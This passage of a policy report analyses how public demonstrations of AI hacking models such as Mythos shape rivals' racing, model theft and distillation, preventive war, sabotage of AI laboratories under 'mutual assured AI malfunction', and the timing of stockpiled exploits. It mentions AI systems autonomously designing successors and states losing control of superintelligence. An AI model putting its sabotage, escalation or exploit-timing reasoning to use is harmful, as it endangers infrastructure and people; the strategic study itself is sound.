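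The winner was Mayhem, built by a Pittsburgh team called ForAllSecure. It then competed against 14 human teams in a hacking contest at the DEF CON conference. Mayhem was ahead of two of them for a while but finished last, according to *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Chinese policymakers had been following the contest since DARPA announced it in 2014. One of them was Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a think tank under China's industry ministry who led the writing of a national plan for AI. Xu called Mayhem's brief lead over human teams the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity". In a 2017 article about American machines for automated attack and defence, Xu argued that China had to speed up development of its own.

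Later that year China held its first International Robot Hacking Game in Wuhan. It tested the same abilities as the American contest, and the teams decorated their server racks in the same style. Of the 22 teams, three came from abroad, including one that had reached DARPA's final. The National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military academy, won. The Ministry of State Security helped supervise the contest, and military institutions later ran others. By Cary's count, China had held at least a dozen such contests by 2021, including preliminary rounds.

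Winners received only about $50,000, compared with $250,000 in private contests. Cary explains that universities and companies took part largely because national strategy documents had made automated hacking tools a political priority, and an organisation that could have helped but did not would have been out of step with the Communist Party. DARPA, by contrast, had planned no second Cyber Grand Challenge when Cary wrote in 2021, and had divided the research among separate programmes. China therefore did more than the United States to keep public contests going in the five years after the demonstration.

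Xu's article is good evidence of influence because an official stated the reason for a proposal, and the contest that followed closely resembled the American one. It does not show how much less China would have done without DARPA. Xi Jinping had already declared in 2014 that China should become a "cyber powerhouse". AlphaGo's victory had also impressed Xu, and in 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through Chinese networks and alarmed the government. DARPA's demonstration may mainly have shaped the form of China's effort.

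Cary recommended that the United States consider spending more on the technology, perhaps through new public contests with larger prizes. A Chinese programme that an American demonstration had helped to inspire had become an argument for a larger American budget.

### Qihoo 360 and the "Chinese Mythos"

On 24 June 2026, eleven weeks after the Mythos announcement, Qihoo 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented two AI tools at a security conference in Beijing. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that one, Tulongfeng, searches for software flaws and the other, Yitianzhen, automates defence. Zhou called Tulongfeng "China's version of Mythos" and said that such a powerful weapon could not be left to others.

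Zhou's speech appealed to the fear of falling behind. Zhou warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese software with Mythos while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. According to *Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026), Zhou complained that China had been left out of Project Glasswing and compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon". A Chinese equivalent would provide a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", much as nuclear states deter each other.

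The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose. Tulongfeng might find flaws that China could use in retaliation, but Zhou's example is an American search for weak points in Chinese systems. Intelligence agencies search for such weaknesses all the time, so the threat of retaliation is a hard way to deter them. A tool that helped Chinese companies find and patch the flaws first would counter the threat more directly, through deterrence by denial.

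Zhou also cited a US government order from that month requiring Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Fable 5, a less powerful relative of Mythos. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes Zhou as calling the order an attempt to form "an absolute monopoly over this strategic asset". With the order, Zhou could point to an action by the US government as well as the company's April announcement.

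360 reported that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3 per cent. The rest may also be real, but Reuters could not verify either figure, and 360 had not submitted the tool to an independent test like the one AISI ran on Mythos Preview. A raw count is also a poor measure of difficulty, since one flaw that gives control of a server matters more than hundreds that only crash a program.

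Zhou admitted that Chinese models still had a "20 per cent-30 per cent gap in base capability", but didn't make clear what the percentage measured. 360 proposed to make up for the gap by giving a weaker model flaw databases, automated tools and the methods of its human experts, and Zhou claimed that this gave Tulongfeng abilities equivalent to those of Mythos. The approach is plausible, since good tools can make a model much more effective. The admission also suited 360, because customers would have less need for these additions if Chinese models were already as good as American ones.

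Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies Chinese hacking, had examined 360's earlier claims in April. According to SecurityWeek, Benincasa thought the company's abilities were significant but weaker than those reported for Mythos, and closer to those of Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws. Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with discovering one Windows flaw that 360 claimed to have found.

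Benincasa was more concerned that Chinese government agencies could use the flaws for intrusions, since Chinese law requires researchers to report flaws to those agencies before publishing them. A commercial race between 360 and Anthropic can therefore give the Chinese state more flaws to exploit, even if 360 sells only defensive products.

360 was already working on automated flaw-finding before the Mythos announcement. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that the company had said in recent months that its AI agent had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws, some of them in Microsoft Office. Earlier in the year, 360 had announced tools for building chains of exploits. As early as 2021, Cary quoted its chief executive as calling automated flaw-finding an "Assassin's Mace" for China, a term for a weapon that gives a weaker side an advantage over a stronger one.

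The total that 360 reported more than tripled between April and June. The company may have spent more on the search after seeing Mythos, improved a tool it was already building, or counted differently for a product launch.

The April announcement's influence is easier to see in how 360 distributed its tools. Leiphone's *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋*, a Chinese report on the conference, describes a cooperation plan called "Shield of Rock", which offers the tools first to important Chinese technology suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure. The first members included the makers of the Kylin operating system and Phytium chips. Zhou said that the United States was using Glasswing to protect its own infrastructure and that China needed its own system of cooperation. He could not have made that comparison before April, because Glasswing did not exist. It is less clear whether the plan speeds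 up Chinese research, since it also gives 360 a list of customers.

### Z.ai's open-weight models

Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory formerly called Zhipu AI, makes general-purpose models rather than specialised security tools. It offered GLM-5.2 to paying users on 13 June. Three days later it released the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

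In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026), the American researcher Nathan Lambert noted that laboratories seldom release a model on a weekend. He thought Z.ai wanted to take advantage of the criticism of Anthropic as hostile to open science in the days after Washington restricted Fable 5. If so, the restriction and the quarrel around it affected the launch date more than the April demonstration did. Moving a launch by a few days is also a much smaller response than moving a research programme by months.

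Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fell well short of Mythos in a US government test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February that Mythos Preview had far outperformed at attacking Firefox. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, predicted that a Mythos-class Chinese model would arrive before the first quarter of 2027.

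On 14 August, Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, and said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's description, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploitation. Both models share a base model, so all the gains came from post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model's skill at particular kinds of task. Z.ai wrote that cyber ability had "developed faster than we expected".

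Z.ai also copied some of Anthropic's caution. It gave selected partners access first and limited the most sensitive functions to verified users, in language that reminded the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen of Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI governance organisation, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. A demonstration can thus make rivals more cautious as well as more ambitious. The precautions were temporary, however. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of testing with its security partners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI still required organisations to register to use their strongest cyber models.

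Other Chinese laboratories were further behind. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the most recent leading models. If the Mythos announcement led laboratories across China to speed up, their results by summer were uneven.

Each Chinese release also worked as a demonstration for American readers. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described China's progress as one of the biggest unknowns in AI security, just after GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills were close to the best. An American company that wants fewer limits on its research can use GLM-5.3 as an argument, as Zhou did with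 Mythos.

### Theft and distillation

A rival can also catch up by taking what the leader has already made. A spy or intruder can steal a model's weights, giving a country with enough computing power to run the model its full capability without repeating the research. A laboratory can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The distilled model is usually weaker than the original, but distillation costs much less than discovering the same methods independently.

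A demonstration makes theft more attractive because it shows rivals which company's files are worth the risk. It helps less with distillation, which requires access to the model's answers. Competitors saw evidence of what Mythos Preview could do, but they had little material to train on because Anthropic kept the model from the public. Still, each additional organisation with access is another possible source of leaks, and competitors can also train on answers from a later model that is sold to the public.

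Copying is easiest when the demonstration includes the method. A participant in DARPA's contest published its code, and a person familiar with the Wuhan contest told Cary that one Chinese team had entered a copy of it. The team did not win. Cary also cites an MIT Technology Review report that the Chinese government watched hacking competitions for new techniques and quickly used some of them for surveillance in Xinjiang.

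The gap between American and Chinese models can narrow because Chinese labs do more research, or only because they get better at copying through theft and distillation. Either could explain the shrinking lag that AISI measured in cyber tasks. Z.ai says that post-training produced the gains in GLM-5.3, but this does not show whether copying contributed, because post-training can include practice on problems with automatic checks, training on another model's answers, or both.

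### What would show that the demonstration was the cause

Ding suggests comparing a competitor's actions with the plans it had before the warning, and distinguishing a push for new capability from wider access for defenders. OpenAI, for example, had been running a programme of cyber access for trusted users since February and expanded it shortly after Anthropic's announcement. The expansion looks like a response, but Ding concludes that the public record is not enough to establish whether Anthropic changed OpenAI's release schedule.

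Several Chinese projects appeared soon after the Mythos announcement but probably began before it, so their timing doesn't show that the announcement prompted them. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) described the company's use of AI agents to find unknown flaws. It came out on 9 April, two days after the announcement, so the work must have started earlier. GLM-5.2 appeared ten weeks after the announcement, but a laboratory usually needs longer than that to plan and train a new base model.

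GLM-5.3 fits the timing better. Z.ai launched the model four months after the Mythos announcement, so it could have aimed the post-training at cyber tasks after seeing what Anthropic had achieved. But Z.ai's remark about unexpectedly fast progress suggests that much of the skill was a by-product of training for other work. A record of how Z.ai divided its computing time before and after 7 April would help decide between these explanations.

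Public statements are weaker evidence because the speakers stood to gain from making them. 360 works for businesses and government bodies, and Zhou sits on China's top political advisory body, as Quartz noted. Z.ai also needed attention. When it launched GLM-5.3, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst called its finances "completely unsustainable", according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A company in either position would have compared its product to Mythos whether or not Mythos had changed its plans, so the comparison is almost no evidence that it did.

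Official concern also doesn't establish that a demonstration led a rival to speed up. Chen Yixin's September article shows that the head of a powerful ministry took Mythos seriously, but not what the ministry then funded.

A researcher with access to Chinese budgets could adapt the method Xiao used to study AlphaGo, and compare spending on AI for cyber operations with spending in fields that Mythos hardly affected, such as medical imaging or translation. Even a clear difference might overstate the demonstration's effect, because Washington's June order and the reports about the NSA came in the same year. Procurement records might separate these causes. If a Chinese ministry had ordered cyber models before the June events, cited Mythos in the order and paid for work that nobody had planned in March, that would be much better evidence than Zhou's speech.

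## When a demonstration could invite sabotage or preventive attack

A government that doubts it can catch up in time may try to slow its rival down instead. It could sabotage a laboratory's computers, or go to war while it still expects to win. A demonstration affects that choice by changing the government's forecast of how strong the rival will be in a few years.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things both sides want, so two states that could foresee the outcome would do better to agree on it in advance and share what the fighting would have destroyed. One common explanation for why they sometimes fight anyway is that each conceals its strength and resolve, so the other misjudges them. If that were the whole explanation, an accurate demonstration would always make war less likely.

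Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that better information can also make war more likely. In the 1930s, British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became more certain that he wanted more than they were willing to concede.

Powell traced preventive war to a commitment problem. Suppose one of two states is growing stronger. While still weak, it can try to keep the peace by promising its rival a generous share of whatever they dispute, now and later. But the rival knows that the growing state will want better terms once it is strong, and that no court or world government will enforce the promise. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rival does better by fighting early, even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

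A simple case shows how a demonstration could matter. A declining state and a rising state compete for something worth one unit in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both units. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability p1 and in the second with probability p2. A war in either period reduces each side's payoff by c, and a unit in the second period is worth as much as a unit in the first.

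By attacking at once, the declining state expects 2p1 − c. If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it in the first period is the whole unit. In the second period the rising state need only offer what the declining state could get by fighting, which is p2 − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p2 − c, and the declining state attacks if

2p1 − p2 > 1.

The cost of war drops out because the declining state bears it either way, by fighting now or by accepting poor terms later.

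Suppose p1 is 0.7 and the declining state's analysts expect p2 to be 0.5. The left side is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the state waits. A laboratory in the rising state then demonstrates a powerful model, and the analysts lower p2 to 0.3. The left side rises to 1.1 and the declining state attacks, although its chance of winning a war today has not changed.

The result depends on how much the rising state can credibly offer. Powell assumes that it would keep any promise that left it at least as well off as fighting. On that assumption, the declining state could get up to p2 + c in the second period, where c is the cost of war to each side, and it attacks only if 2p1 − p2 > 1 + 2c. With 2p1 − p2 at 1.1, it attacks only if c is below 0.05, a twentieth of what is at stake in one period. Even in the less generous version, the rising state cannot leave its rival with less than nothing, so with these figures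 the declining state never attacks once c reaches 0.4, which is far below the cost of a nuclear war.

Powell also analysed a rivalry that continues indefinitely, in which fighting destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute. A patient declining state attacks if

Δ × (1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the expected fall in its chance of winning. If the state expects its chance to fall from 0.7 to 0.5, it attacks when war would destroy less than about 17 per cent of what is at stake. If it expects a fall to 0.3, it attacks when war would destroy less than about 29 per cent. By lowering the forecast, the demonstration makes some more destructive wars seem worth fighting.

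Pre-emptive attacks arise in much the same way. If striking first is a large advantage, a state shifts power towards its opponent each time it waits, because the opponent then has the chance to strike first. A model that could disable an enemy's networks in the opening hours of a war would add to that advantage.

### What the two-period case leaves out

A demonstration also gives a rival information about current capabilities. Mythos Preview was a working model when Anthropic announced it, so a foreign government might have lowered its estimate of its chances in a war that year as well as in a later one. If p1 falls from 0.7 to 0.6 while p2 falls to 0.3, the left side goes back to 0.9 and the state waits. Because the formula doubles p1, a fall in p1 offsets a fall in p2 that is twice as large. A laboratory may therefore discourage an attack by showing a finished capability, but it gives a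 rival more reason to attack if it mainly advertises what it will have in two years.

The case also assumes that the shift in power lasts. Patell and Guest point out that adversaries might expect an American advantage to be temporary, because they could catch up in AI or gain strength in another field. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, which gives Beijing a reason to wait. Russia has less reason to expect to catch up.

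In the two-period case, a victory settles the dispute for good. An attack on a country's AI programme might only delay it, and would probably make the country more determined to continue. But the two-period case also leaves out sabotage, which costs much less than war and may allow a state to slow the shift in power.

Finally, both states in the case know the probabilities. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro, who argue that uncertainty can cause a preventive war whether or not the other state is trying to shift the balance. Their main example is the 2003 Iraq War. The Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme.

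Debs and Monteiro's argument supports openness more strongly than Powell's does, because a state that could prove it had no dangerous project would remove the reason to attack it. Public demonstrations provide only part of that proof. In April, Anthropic could show what its own model could do, but it could not show that no other American laboratory or agency had something more advanced.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

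In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They were concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A state that alone possessed it might develop new weapons fast enough to dominate all the others, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected rival states to threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, and hoped the threat would discourage states from trying to build it.

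A state following this approach begins with espionage, to learn how far a rival's project has got. If it sees a danger, it can covertly interfere with a model's training. If that fails, it can launch larger cyberattacks on the data centres, then damage the buildings or their power supply. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how much further escalation could go, from hired criminals cutting fibre-optic cables to missile strikes and even nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics over a wide area. The rival also learns from each act of sabotage that a larger one may follow, and has time to negotiate.

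Nuclear deterrence works by punishment after an attack. MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial, because sabotage is supposed to stop the project from succeeding. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM does not require retaliation, or even that the victim know who was responsible. They describe it as pre-emption. In this report's terms, the sabotage would usually be preventive, because the rival being sabotaged would not be about to attack anyone, although they regard a bid for superintelligence as an imminent threat in itself.

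### What demonstrations contribute to MAIM

MAIM works only if states can see each other's progress. A government cannot interrupt a project it does not know about, and a state that expects its project to go unnoticed has no reason to fear interruption. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways this could go wrong. American spies might miss a new Chinese method until it was too late to respond. Or they might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and set off a needless attack. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side strikes early because it expects the other to do so.

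Arnold considers the physical signs of AI progress (chips, computing power and data centres) an unreliable guide, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models.

A cyber demonstration helps rivals judge AI progress because it measures what a model can do, regardless of the hardware used. An analyst who has watched scores rise for two years in the AI Security Institute's tests is less likely to mistake the next rise for a sudden breakaway.

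But Hendrycks and his colleagues worried most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. A model's success at breaking into a simulated network reveals very little about whether its developer is doing this. The developer also decides when to publish and may have a stronger, unannounced model. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos and associated national security offices, warns that other countries would try to keep any breakthrough of strategic value secret. A state making a secret bid for dominance would be unlikely to invite a foreign institute to test its best model, so demonstrations are least likely to come from the projects that MAIM is meant to stop.

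Demonstrations also make the threat of sabotage more believable. A model that can take over a company's network might also be able to take over an AI laboratory's. Chinese officials who read that the NSA had Mythos could reasonably worry about their own laboratories, and American officials have the same reason to worry as Chinese models improve. But a laboratory can also use its model to fix flaws in its own systems. If cyberattacks on laboratories stopped working, a state that still wanted to halt a project would have to consider physical attack.

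Sabotage is a poor way to remove a capability that a rival has already demonstrated. A trained model is a set of files, and its owner can keep copies in several places. After the April announcement, an attack on a data centre might have delayed the successor to Mythos Preview but probably would not have eliminated Mythos Preview itself.

### Where to draw the line

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no clear red line. Everyone would recognise a nuclear strike, but AI advances in small steps, so a leading state could keep advancing without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act.

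Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is such a line, and that deterrence can work with vague lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no state has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russian pilots approach NATO territory more cautiously because they might be shot down.

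These comparisons support vague threats in general more than they support this one. Both sides can see a blackout or an intruding aircraft, but the handover of research to AI is gradual and happens inside companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. An outsider would have trouble telling when that help became autonomous research.

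In principle, governments could use a published test as the threshold for sabotage or attack, because a model either passes it or does not. But if a rival announced that it would sabotage any laboratory whose model passed, laboratories would have a strong reason to stop running the test or to keep the results secret.

### Whether sabotage would work in time

The speed of a recursion could also be a problem for MAIM. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They reply that most projections give months or years. Delaney adds that a very slow recursion would also undermine MAIM, because rivals would keep up and not need to attack. MAIM therefore best suits a recursion fast enough to put the leader far ahead but slow enough for others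 to react first.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state, which could spread training across many sites, put data centres underground, or rebuild whatever an attacker destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily. They add that the supply chains for that hardware are fragile, most laboratories have lax security, and a company that stopped to fix these problems would fall behind its competitors. This is a good answer while training remains concentrated, but it would weaken if developers learned to train leading models across many small sites.

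Even effective sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Whether this holds depends on how often sabotage succeeds and how much the attempt costs. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and an attempt costs 15. If sabotage stops nine attempts in ten, the expected gain is 10, which is less than the cost, and the state does better to give up. If sabotage stops only eight in ten, the expected gain is 20 and the state goes ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would be useful even then, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack.

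### Escalation

Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If American officials expected this, they would not take a Chinese threat of sabotage seriously.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Without it, they argue, frightened states would still attack, but with less warning and poorer intelligence. They want states to discuss red lines in advance, escalate in small steps and verify each other's activities. The original proposal also included building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

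The motive for sabotage does not depend on a doctrine, but a doctrine can make governments more willing to act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that norms will shift towards accepting sabotage as self-defence. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney thought governments regarded missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable, though Iranian strikes have since weakened that norm. Governments that came to see attacks on laboratories as legitimate would probably carry them out on weaker evidence, and so risk acting on the kind of false alarm that Arnold fears.

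### How likely an attack is

Delaney breaks the descriptive case for MAIM into three claims and gives his own probability for each. He thinks it 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Then

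0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25,

so he gives about a 25 per cent chance that these pressures will slow AI development by six months or more.

A cyber demonstration is mainly relevant to the first claim. Delaney observes that many influential people in China seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and an impressive American model might change their minds. But even if it made them certain, the product would rise only to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The remaining doubt is about what the two governments would dare to do, and a test of hacking skill provides little evidence about that.

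Estimates of the likelihood of outright preventive war vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that such a war is likely, and cite a RAND working paper by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash in support. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless, such as running a data centre. An attack might also fail to eliminate the programme. Since nobody has yet seen a superintelligent system, policymakers are likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

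A demonstration weakens this last reason but doesn't affect the other two. An official who has read that a model took over a defended network in hours may find further surprises easier to believe. The complacency that Rendall and colleagues describe lowers the risk of preventive war, so a demonstration that ends it could raise that risk somewhat, while also helping governments take the dangers of AI seriously.

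Rendall and colleagues do not rule out war. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it could clearly see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A conflict could also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war more plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others.

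The low RAND estimate is more persuasive for a cyber demonstration like that of April 2026. Mythos Preview did not threaten to disarm China, Chinese laboratories could expect to match it fairly soon, and the damage from a war would have far outweighed the advantage. Covert sabotage is more plausible because it takes few resources and the attacker can deny it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services and military hackers prepare to disrupt their rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. Delaney argues that Russia may be more tempted than China because it has little prospect of competing in AI.

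### When to use a stockpiled exploit

A state considering sabotage also has to decide when to use the exploits it has saved. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice mathematically. Using an exploit now may reveal it to the target, but if the state waits, someone may patch the flaw first.

The model has two central quantities. Persistence, P, is the probability that an unused exploit will still work a year later. Stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work a year later if its owner uses it now. Each year the owner sees how much is at stake and uses the exploit if the stakes reach a chosen threshold. The exploit's value, V, is given by

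V = q × (G + w × S × V) + (1 − q) × w × P × V,

where q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is the present value of one unit of gain next year. The first half of the right side covers the years in which the owner uses the exploit, and the second half covers the years in which it waits. Solving for V gives

V = q × G ÷ [1 − w × P + q × w × (P − S)].

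In their main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, as with the roll of a die. They set w at 0.9 and assume that using an exploit halves its chance of surviving the year. The value of the exploit then depends on the threshold as follows:

| Use the exploit when the stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.88 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 6.32 | 4.22 |
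| 3 | 6.52 | 3.95 |
| 4 | 6.37 | 3.42 |
| 5 | 5.64 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 3.88 | 1.49 |

If an exploit has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year, its owner does best to wait until the stakes are at least 3 before using it. If that chance falls to 40 per cent, the owner does best to use it immediately, whatever the stakes.

Stuxnet fits this reasoning. The program relied on four zero-days, any of which somebody might have found and patched, so its makers had reason to use it soon. They had also hidden it well enough to escape detection for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev contrast this with China's decision in 2010 to halt rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China's hold on the market would probably have lasted for years, but using it so openly prompted other countries to develop their own supplies. In their view, China should have saved this pressure for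 a more important dispute.

### Mass patching and the incentive to hurry

Axelrod and Iliev concluded that when more people search for flaws, each stockpiled exploit becomes less likely to last, and its owner has reason to use it sooner. They were writing about the growing trade in zero-days, so applying their conclusion to the AI-assisted patching of 2026 is an inference, though a fairly direct one. In 2014 they cited evidence that other researchers had independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years, which implied that a stockpiled exploit's chance of lasting was close to 1. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found had lasted 27 years. A government holding a similar flaw in April 2026 would have had to revise its estimate of how long the flaw would stay secret.

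The incentive to hurry applies mostly to exploits that their owners had expected to last. An exploit with a 10 per cent chance of being patched each month will probably not survive the year, and in Axelrod and Iliev's example its owner should already use it at the first opportunity. Faster patching makes such an exploit less valuable but does not change the best time to use it. An exploit with a monthly risk of 1 per cent has an 89 per cent chance of surviving the year, but if AI raises that risk to 10 per cent, its owner has reason to use it sooner.

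The best threshold also depends on how the stakes are distributed. In international politics a few crises matter far more than everything else, so Axelrod and Iliev suggest stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 as an alternative. With the other figures unchanged, these stakes give a best threshold of 16 when persistence is 0.9 and 4 when it is 0.4. Lower persistence still makes the owner less patient, but the owner keeps the exploit in reserve when little is at stake.

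Better detection has the opposite effect. If defenders use AI to notice intrusions quickly, an exploit is less likely to survive its first use, so its owner has more reason to save it for something important. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold is 1 when stealth is 0.8 and 3 when stealth is 0.1. Faster patching combined with better detection may therefore have little effect on timing, or an effect that varies by target.

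In the die example every use brings some gain, which is often true of espionage but not of destructive attacks. A government that shut down a foreign power station when tensions were low would gain little and might face retaliation, so it would probably let the exploit expire. A government rushing to use an exploit before the flaw is patched is more likely to spy or plant hidden access, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Defensive patching could therefore lead to intrusions that look like preparation for an attack.

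States with good AI models of their own have less reason to hurry, since they can replace the exploits they lose. The pressure is mainly on governments that found their exploits by hand and cannot find new flaws as fast as others repair the old ones. Such a government is also a declining state in Powell's sense, because its chance of sabotaging a rival's laboratory shrinks over time.

To tell whether the April announcement caused a rush, investigators would need to know how many zero-days state hackers used before and after it, and whether they began using them on less important targets. Neither the attacks on neglected systems that the NCSC reported in November nor the NSA's warning about QTFY shows such a change. A count of discovered zero-day attacks could also mislead, because defenders with better tools would find more of them even if attackers behaved as before.

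## How AI cyber capability affects confidence in nuclear forces

An exploit would be most dangerous if it worked against the systems that control nuclear weapons. A nuclear state deters attack mainly through its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, known as second-strike capability. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani calls this the "central pillar" of nuclear deterrence.

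A second strike requires surviving missiles, sensors that detect the attack, leaders who decide on a response, and a way to get their order to crews who can carry it out. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) lists ways a hacker might disrupt this process, such as blinding the sensors, blocking a genuine order, sending a false one or interfering with a missile's guidance. American warning systems have raised false alarms because of loose circuits, faulty computer parts and a training tape of a nuclear war loaded by mistake. If such failures can happen by accident, an attacker could in principle cause them on purpose, but would need good intelligence and would have to avoid discovery.

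### What a state might do if it doubts its second strike

A government that no longer trusts this chain can protect its forces in several ways, all of them risky. It can put them on alert and disperse them, sending submarines to sea and mobile missile launchers out of their bases. That makes the weapons harder to destroy, but the other side may think it is about to be attacked.

The government can also delegate authority in advance, so that local commanders may fire if they lose contact with the capital. More people can then start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to partly automate this step. According to most accounts, Perimeter would look for signs of a nuclear attack, try to contact the General Staff and, if nobody answered, pass launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about whether it was fully deployed.

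Finally, the government can fire early, either by launching as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles or by striking first because it expects to lose the use of its weapons. This makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) uses the case to show how much can depend on a person who has the time and confidence to doubt a machine.

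### Open weapons and secret access

Gartzke and Lindsay think the greatest danger comes from a state that doesn't doubt its second strike when it should. They start from a difference between nuclear and cyber weapons. The Soviet Union could parade missiles through Red Square because knowing about them did not help anyone stop them. This openness let both superpowers make similar estimates of what a war would do to them, which made it easier to settle disputes without fighting.

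A state with access to a rival's command system has to keep that access secret, because the rival would close it if it found out. The state with access therefore knows that the balance of power has shifted, but its rival does not. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. The rival cannot credibly promise to leave the weakness unrepaired after hearing about it, and the lack of an enforceable promise hinders a settlement, as it does in preventive war.

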